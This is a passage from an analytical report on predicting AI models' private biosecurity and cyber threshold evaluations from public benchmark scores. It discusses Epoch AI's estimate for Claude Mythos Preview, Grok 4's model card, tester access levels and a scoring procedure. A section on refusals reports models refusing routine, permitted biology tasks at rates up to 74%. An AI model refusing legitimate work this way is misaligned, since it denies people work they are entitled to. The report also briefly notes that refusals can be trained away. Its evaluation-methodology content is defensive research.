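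The models are also too similar for a fair test of premise 4. A four-point rise in VCT is within the benchmark's margin of error. Even if VCT predicted the AAV score well, a rise that small would imply only a small improvement in the AAV score, which noise could easily hide. Comparing o3 and Astra, whose VCT scores are 14 points apart, would be much more informative if OpenAI ran both on its private tasks.

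The cyber results for the same two models look quite different:

| Public test | Gain from Sol to Astra | Private test | Gain from Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 32 points | Sandbox Bench | 41 points |
| ExploitBench | 21.5 | Internal ExploitBench port | 33.5 |
| ExploitGym | 12 | CyScenarioBench, average success | 32 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 6 | FrontierCyber | 23 |

All eight scores rose from Sol to Astra, so someone who saw only the public gains would have correctly guessed that Astra would also do better on OpenAI's and Irregular's private tests. The size of the private gains would have been harder to guess. The public gains range from 6 to 32 points, and three of the four private gains are about equal to the largest public gain or exceed it. This is partly because Sol had solved so little of the private tests, which left Astra more room to improve.

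Premise 4 therefore has better support in cybersecurity than in biology, at least for the direction of change between two models from one company. A likely reason is that the cyber tests share more skills than the biology tests do. Most cyber tests require a model to read code, find a flaw and build a working attack. In biology, predicting measurements for hundreds of protein variants depends more on statistics and specialised software than diagnosing a failed virology experiment does.

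### Evidence for a common factor

Someone who expects public scores to predict private ones could reply that a few noisy pairs are weak evidence compared with the results from dozens of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects differ. Ho and colleagues found that a single ability number for each model accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

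Those benchmarks helped to determine the ability numbers, so some agreement is guaranteed. Ho and colleagues also ran a harder check on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. They fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation. This is close to what the outsider wants to do, because METR's results were not part of the index.

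Single benchmarks did worse in the same check. Only 18 of the 38 shared enough models with METR's data, and their median was 62%. Some of them, including the coding test SWE-bench Verified, predicted worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, so a high figure is easy to get by chance. An outsider should therefore collect as many public scores as possible instead of relying on one that looks similar to the private test.

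VCT seems to follow general ability too. The models o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Sol and Astra rank in the same order on VCT as on the ECI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Sol an ECI of 162 and Astra 166. A line through o3 and Sol predicts a VCT score of about 57% for Astra, which scored 57.8%.

This evidence is weaker because the five models also came out in that order, and any two abilities that improve every year will look related over a long enough period. For example, models might get better at both chess and translation from 2023 to 2026, yet this year's best chess model might be poor at translation. To test premise 4, an outsider should compare models released at about the same time.

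Ability also predicts scores less well when the models are close in ability. If it explains 85% of the variation across models from several generations, it would explain only about 26% among models spread over a quarter of that range, assuming the errors stay the same size. Outsiders usually want to compare this year's flagship models, which are close in ability. This can explain why Astra, four ECI points above Sol, scores higher than Sol on almost none of the biology tests, even though benchmarks share a strong common factor.

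Ho and colleagues also found systematic exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They cite an analysis by Burnham (2025), who found that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The larger is general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

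Such differences also exist within one model. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index. The frontier has advanced by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so the six-point gap corresponds to about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. Ranking the two models by overall score would have put them in the wrong order on a private coding test.

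Public scores may be worse at predicting the result of a biological threshold evaluation, since Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A low general score is therefore poor reassurance about a model trained specifically for biology.

### From a predicted score to a threshold

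Even a correct prediction of the private score may do little to establish whether a model has a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, an outsider initially put the chance that a model had such a capability at 20%. If half of the models without the capability pass the private test, a known pass raises that estimate to 32%, and a known fail lowers it to 2%. If the outsider can only predict with 80% confidence that the model will pass, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 26%, which is six points above the starting estimate. This assumes that the public score gives no information about the capability beyond what it predicts about the private score.

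OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help, but most threshold evaluations test the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured how access to AI changed people's performance on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered the shorter questions, with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on computing tasks lasting up to 13 hours, each either with AI or without it. Those with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

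AI helped a great deal. After adjustment, it raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. But a model's own score was an unreliable guide to what people achieved with it:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| MBCT | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
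| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |

On HPCT, novices with AI did as well as the average model and better than the experts. On MBCT, models alone easily beat the experts, but novices with AI did worse than the experts. A developer who compared only the model with the experts would have reached the same conclusion on both tests, even though the novices' results differed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think the participants often failed to use the models' full abilities, partly because it was hard to know when to trust the models.

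The benefit also depended on what other resources the novices had. On a long virology task, those with AI scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the most important published paper, so there was less left for AI to find. The researchers had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable. On one ABC-Bench programming task, by contrast, AI raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%.

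The study also doesn't settle whether a model meets the High threshold. The non-science group was small, participants knew whether they had AI, and the models date from 2025. Above all, every task took place on a computer, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues call the effect of AI on physical laboratory work an urgent open question. A novice would also need materials, equipment and practical skill to create a real threat.

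*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far the results of biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner's research notes for the review cover benchmarks, trials with human participants, screening of DNA orders and developers' safety frameworks. A risk estimate needs all of these, because the danger from a model also depends on who tries to misuse it and whether a DNA supplier would stop them, and a VCT score measures neither.

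The public score can sometimes be better evidence about novices than the private result it is supposed to predict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured how novices perform on VCT with and without AI, so an outsider has some data connecting that test to human performance. OpenAI's card for Astra gives no such comparison for TroubleshootingBench. If Plover did well on VCT, the outsider could reason from the novice study, allowing for its limits, instead of first estimating a score on a private test whose connection to novices is unknown.

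Both kinds of score can miss what matters for the Critical threshold. In the account Turner quotes, the two pandemic scientists OpenAI invited judged that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to combine known biological concepts into anything creative or novel, despite its high VCT score. This weakness is close to one of the obstacles OpenAI expects at the Critical level, and neither a troubleshooting test nor a prediction of protein measurements would have revealed it.

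## Placing models that have no published threshold result

Outsiders have tried to place models that have no published threshold result. The most thorough attempt concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic published a long system card for the model, but the company appears to have no formal threshold for cyber abilities. Outsiders could therefore read many cyber scores but had no finding to compare with OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds.

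Anthropic's main worry was exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could build the separate pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

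### Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In June 2026 Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute with public evidence. It collected scores on about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and combined them into a single ability estimate for each model, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. It then compared these estimates with a linear trend fitted to progress since early 2025.

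The scores came from many places, and several needed adjusting:

| Benchmark | Source of the scores | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Mostly the public leaderboard | About 5% of the task descriptions are too vague, so 95% counts as the maximum |
| ExploitGym | Published counts of successes | Its makers think that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full attack, so 65% counts as the maximum |
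| AISI's simulated networks | AISI's paper and charts | AISI gave no average progress for Mythos Preview on one of the two networks |
| SCONE-Bench | Anthropic, which built the test | The 100% for Mythos Preview comes from a comment on a post |
| XBOW-Web | A chart by the security company XBOW | XBOW did not confirm further details |

The adjustments can be large. A model that exploits 200 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws has exploited 22% of the total, but 34% of the 584 that Epoch AI counts as exploitable. However, replacing the 65% maximum with any other value of 50% or more gives a similar final estimate.

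The benchmarks also differ in how many attempts a model gets. SCONE-Bench gives a model eight chances to exploit each program, while most of the others use the average result of a single attempt. This matters less here than in a direct comparison of percentages, because the method estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark. Extra attempts make a benchmark look easier but don't favour any model, provided that every model took it under the same rule.

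Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was an estimated three months ahead (one to five months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic built SCONE-Bench and supplied its own score, so a cautious reader would want to see the estimate without it.

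Epoch AI also found two reasons why others had seen no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some tests were close to saturated, and some testers had used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April.

A model's lead in months also depends on the estimated rate of progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A model twice as capable as expected would be eight months ahead on the first estimate and less than five on the second. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz denies that Mythos broke the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to train larger models.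 He still thinks its cyber abilities had crossed a worrying line, so whether a model is ahead of the trend is a separate question from whether it has crossed such a line.

### What the estimate leaves out

Finding unknown flaws is a different skill from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding unknown flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic's partners received the model.

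But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Results from curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, support this possibility. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners before, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws, though it seemed better at judging how serious they were.

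There was also little evidence on defended targets. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and left hardened networks with active monitoring to future work. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about well-defended systems, so this result is only weak evidence of whether Mythos Preview would reach it.

One test, CyScenarioBench, does allow a direct comparison with OpenAI's models. Irregular runs it for several developers and confirmed to Epoch AI that the developers' scores are comparable. The figures below for the two OpenAI models come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

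| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Below Critical |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Critical |

Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so Sol must have been below that level. On this test, Mythos Preview scored much closer to Sol than to Astra. The two-point gap between Mythos Preview and Sol is not meaningful, because the test has only ten scenarios, each worth ten points.

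An outsider could reasonably conclude that Mythos Preview was about as good as Sol at long simulated attacks, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI would have judged it below Critical. No model in the table scored between 37% and 59%, OpenAI sets no pass mark on this test, and Irregular may have changed some scenarios between June and September. The choice of test also matters, because Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% on Irregular's evasion challenges, and an outsider with only those scores could not have told which model was Critical.

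### Grok 4 and its seven-page card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about six weeks later, and its main text is seven pages long. It reports these tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, which xAI ran with the model's safeguards removed:

| Test | Grok 4 through the developer interface (API) | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
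| VCT, text-only questions | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench, on errors in laboratory procedures | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 87% | 88% | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 85% | – |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 79% | – | – |
| Cybench, without guidance | 43% | – | – |

All of these are public benchmarks. The card contains no private test of biological or cyber ability, and it doesn't place Grok 4 above or below a capability threshold. xAI judges that the model "overall presents a low risk" with its safeguards in place. A model with safeguards can be low risk and still be very capable, and xAI writes that Grok 4's biology skills significantly exceed the expert baselines. For cybersecurity, the card refers to third-party tests in which the model fell short of a human professional at carrying out complete attacks, but it doesn't name the testers or give any scores.

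A percentage alone can be hard to interpret. For the VCT result, the card doesn't state whether the model had to pick one answer or every true statement, how many attempts it had, or why the web version did 11 points better. Web search could explain the gap, but the web version did slightly worse on BioLP-Bench. With 101 text-only questions, chance alone could produce a gap this large.

Grok 4's 60% is probably not comparable with scores on the full VCT. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test in April 2026, the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, and Grok 4 was probably not nine months ahead of every other model in virology. The text-only questions may be easier, or xAI may have used the single-choice format, in which o1 and o3 scored 59%.

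The Cybench score is easier to interpret. Grok 4 scored 43% in xAI's card, and three months later Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks it was given. Anthropic omitted five tasks, but that can't account for all of a 46-point gap. Still, an outsider can't tell how much a better scaffold would have raised Grok 4's score, so the score is poor evidence that the model was harmless.

### Open-weight models

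Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the developer of an open-weight model publishes no safety report, outsiders can still run every benchmark whose questions they can obtain. They can also train away the model's refusals, which testers of a closed model can do only with the developer's help. A missing system card is therefore less of an obstacle to computing a public score for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

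When a developer has published no results from its private safety evaluations, an outsider has to use a result from another company's model. If the developer hasn't described its training data, outsiders can't rule out contamination, meaning that the data included benchmark questions. A private result predicted from public scores may also be too high if the developer tuned the model to the benchmarks.

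People in the dispute over Mythos Preview have drawn broad conclusions from such evidence. Epoch AI reports a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it unaided in a large program, so this doesn't place those models near Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a conclusion about policy from the spread of open models. He reads a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. His argument requires only that open models are improving quickly, so it doesn't need an estimate of how any one of them would do on a private test.

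### One tester, many models

Many of these difficulties disappear if a single tester runs all the models. An outsider who takes both models' VCT scores from SecureBio's dashboard need not account for differences in format, question set or scoring rules. The dashboard covers more than three years of models and includes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's index.

SecureBio and OpenAI have both tested two models on VCT, which makes it possible to see how far a developer's score differs from an independent one:

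| Model | OpenAI's score | SecureBio's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5%, on a set of 350 questions | About 54%, on 322 questions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong, or 60.2% with refusals left out | 57.8%, with refusals left out |

For Sol, the different question sets could explain the whole gap. SecureBio also says that its 54% is for Sol without Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents.

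When refusals are excluded from both scores for Astra, OpenAI's is 2.4 points higher than SecureBio's. Comparing OpenAI's 55.78% directly with SecureBio's 57.8% would wrongly suggest that SecureBio had elicited better performance from the model. Chance probably explains little of the 2.4-point gap, because both testers used 322 questions and SecureBio's margin across repeated runs of GPT-5.5 was only 0.3 points. Differences in prompts, reasoning effort or model version seem more likely, or the testers may have excluded different refused questions.

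A gap of two or three points is small compared with the 15 points between OpenAI's 59% for o3 and SecureBio's 43.8%, which came from different answer formats. These few cases suggest that readers can use developers' scores once they have matched the answer format and the treatment of refusals. Readers can't do this for Grok 4 using xAI's card.

### Refusals change from week to week

Models can refuse to answer even when they are all tested through the same pipeline. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as those with a concealed hazard.

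Suppose two models each get half of their answered questions right. If the first refuses 7% of a test, its score on the full test would be between about 47% and 54%. If the second refuses 74%, its full score could be anywhere from 13% to 87%. Only the first model's score is usable, even though the tester treated both models the same way.

Refusals also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline questions on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. In both cases the filters around the model changed, not the model itself. An outsider's score from the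 public product therefore needs a date as well as a model name.

### How much access testers get

Testers who work with the developer can avoid many refusals by asking for a version without safeguards. Their access varies in other ways, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels (AL) to describe it. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

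| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can do | Query the model, including helpful-only versions, and switch off filters | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Also inspect and change its internal workings |
| What they learn about internal tests | Brief assertions about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
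| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

In practice, testers often get less time than the first column specifies. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, at most six working days. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it submitted its final report on the 15th working day. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot build scaffolds suited to the model or repeat failed tests. An independent score, like a developer's, may therefore understate a model's ability.

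The row on internal tests matters most for predicting private results. A tester with AL3 access to several companies' models would have both public and private scores for each model. It could publish how well the public scores predict the private ones without revealing any test questions. At AL1, the tester would learn little more than whether its own findings contradict the developer's. OpenAI once gave METR an assurance of this kind.

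### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard for outside assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations to which SecureBio belongs. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the test is about. It differs from the STREAM standard, which covers how a report documents a test, in that it also covers the relationship between tester and developer. SecureBio has published how it applies each part:

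| Topic | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Asks for versions close to release and for versions without safeguards, and states which it received |
| Conflicts of interest | Accepts no funding that depends on the results, and discloses any other funding |
| Independence | Chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions |
| Transparency | Reports the scaffolds, tools, settings, results and period of access |
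| Sensitive information | Withholds hazards and trade secrets, but developers can't remove unfavourable results |

To guard against contamination, SecureBio withholds some questions from everyone and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It also reports only summary scores so that developers can't train for particular tasks, but this means outsiders can't get the question-by-question results they would need to convert scores between versions of the test.

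An NTI (2026) working group on biology evaluations has also taken up the comparability problem. Its plan defines a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure, where the system includes the model, prompts, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards. By that definition, "Grok 4 scored 60% on VCT" is incomplete because it gives only the model, the benchmark and the score.

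### Government testers and the developer's consent

Governments can give testers more standing with developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine several versions of their safety classifiers, along with unpublished details of how they work. In July 2026 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also launched a programme of standardised tests on blind datasets (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*), which should prevent contamination.

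Government institutes face the same conflict between openness and safety as companies. In an exchange of guidance summarised by UK AISI, Canada's institute argues that testers should explain a test's purpose and method as openly as possible but withhold hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards. Outsiders would then know what a score measures but could not reproduce it.

Greater standing does not give outside testers a right to test a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm their own results or to add expertise they lack, and the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate. A company that publishes no threshold result may also refuse outside testers. They can then produce a uniform score only if the model is on sale, and only with its safeguards switched on. Independent testing before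 release is therefore most informative about the companies that already disclose the most.

### A procedure for a single public score

The following steps are for a reader who has one public score for an undisclosed model. As an example, we use Grok 4's 60% on VCT to assess whether Grok 4 would have shown the signs that OpenAI looks for at its High threshold in biology.

1. Write down which system took the test and how. Here it was the API version of Grok 4 in August 2025, without safeguards, on text-only questions. The answer format, number of attempts and reasoning effort are unknown. The web version's 71% is less useful, because web tools may have contributed to it.

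2. Look for an independent score on the same test, and prefer it if the tester disclosed the model version and the refusals. VCT is a good place to start. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public benchmarks in this area. The remaining steps use xAI's figure alone, to find out how much it can support.

3. Find a reference point on the same test. OpenAI's indicative threshold for VCT is 31%, on all 322 questions in the multiple-response format.

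4. Calculate what the missing details allow. If xAI used the multiple-response format, Grok 4 got about 61 of the 101 text-only questions right. The other 221 questions have images, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from 19% (all of those wrong) to 88% (all of them right). To reach 31% it would need 100 correct answers, which means 39 of the 221, or about 18%. Grok 4 would miss the threshold only if it did less than a third as well on image questions as on text. If xAI used the single-choice format instead, the nearest comparisons are o1 and o3, which scored 35% and 44% in the multiple-response one. Grok 4 would probably have passed 31% either way, though two reference models are weak support for the second case.

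5. Ask which errors could overturn the answer. Poor elicitation doesn't threaten the finding that Grok 4 passed, but leaked questions or an undisclosed search tool could. If Grok 4 had scored 20%, the right verdict would be that no placement is justified, because the card gives no evidence of strong elicitation.

6. Predict a private result only from several reference models that have both scores and differ clearly in ability. OpenAI's private High tests cover tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The published results that an outsider could pair with VCT scores come mainly from OpenAI's own recent models, whose VCT scores lie within a few points of one another. They can't support a number for a model from another company.

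7. Check whether the threshold has a measurable condition that the score could meet. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without defining them. OpenAI does publish a number for VCT, but passing it is a warning sign and not a finding.

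The reader can then conclude that Grok 4 probably scored above 31% on the full VCT in August 2025, which is enough to count as one of OpenAI's warning signs for the High threshold. The reader cannot use the public score to estimate how Grok 4 would have done on OpenAI's private tests.
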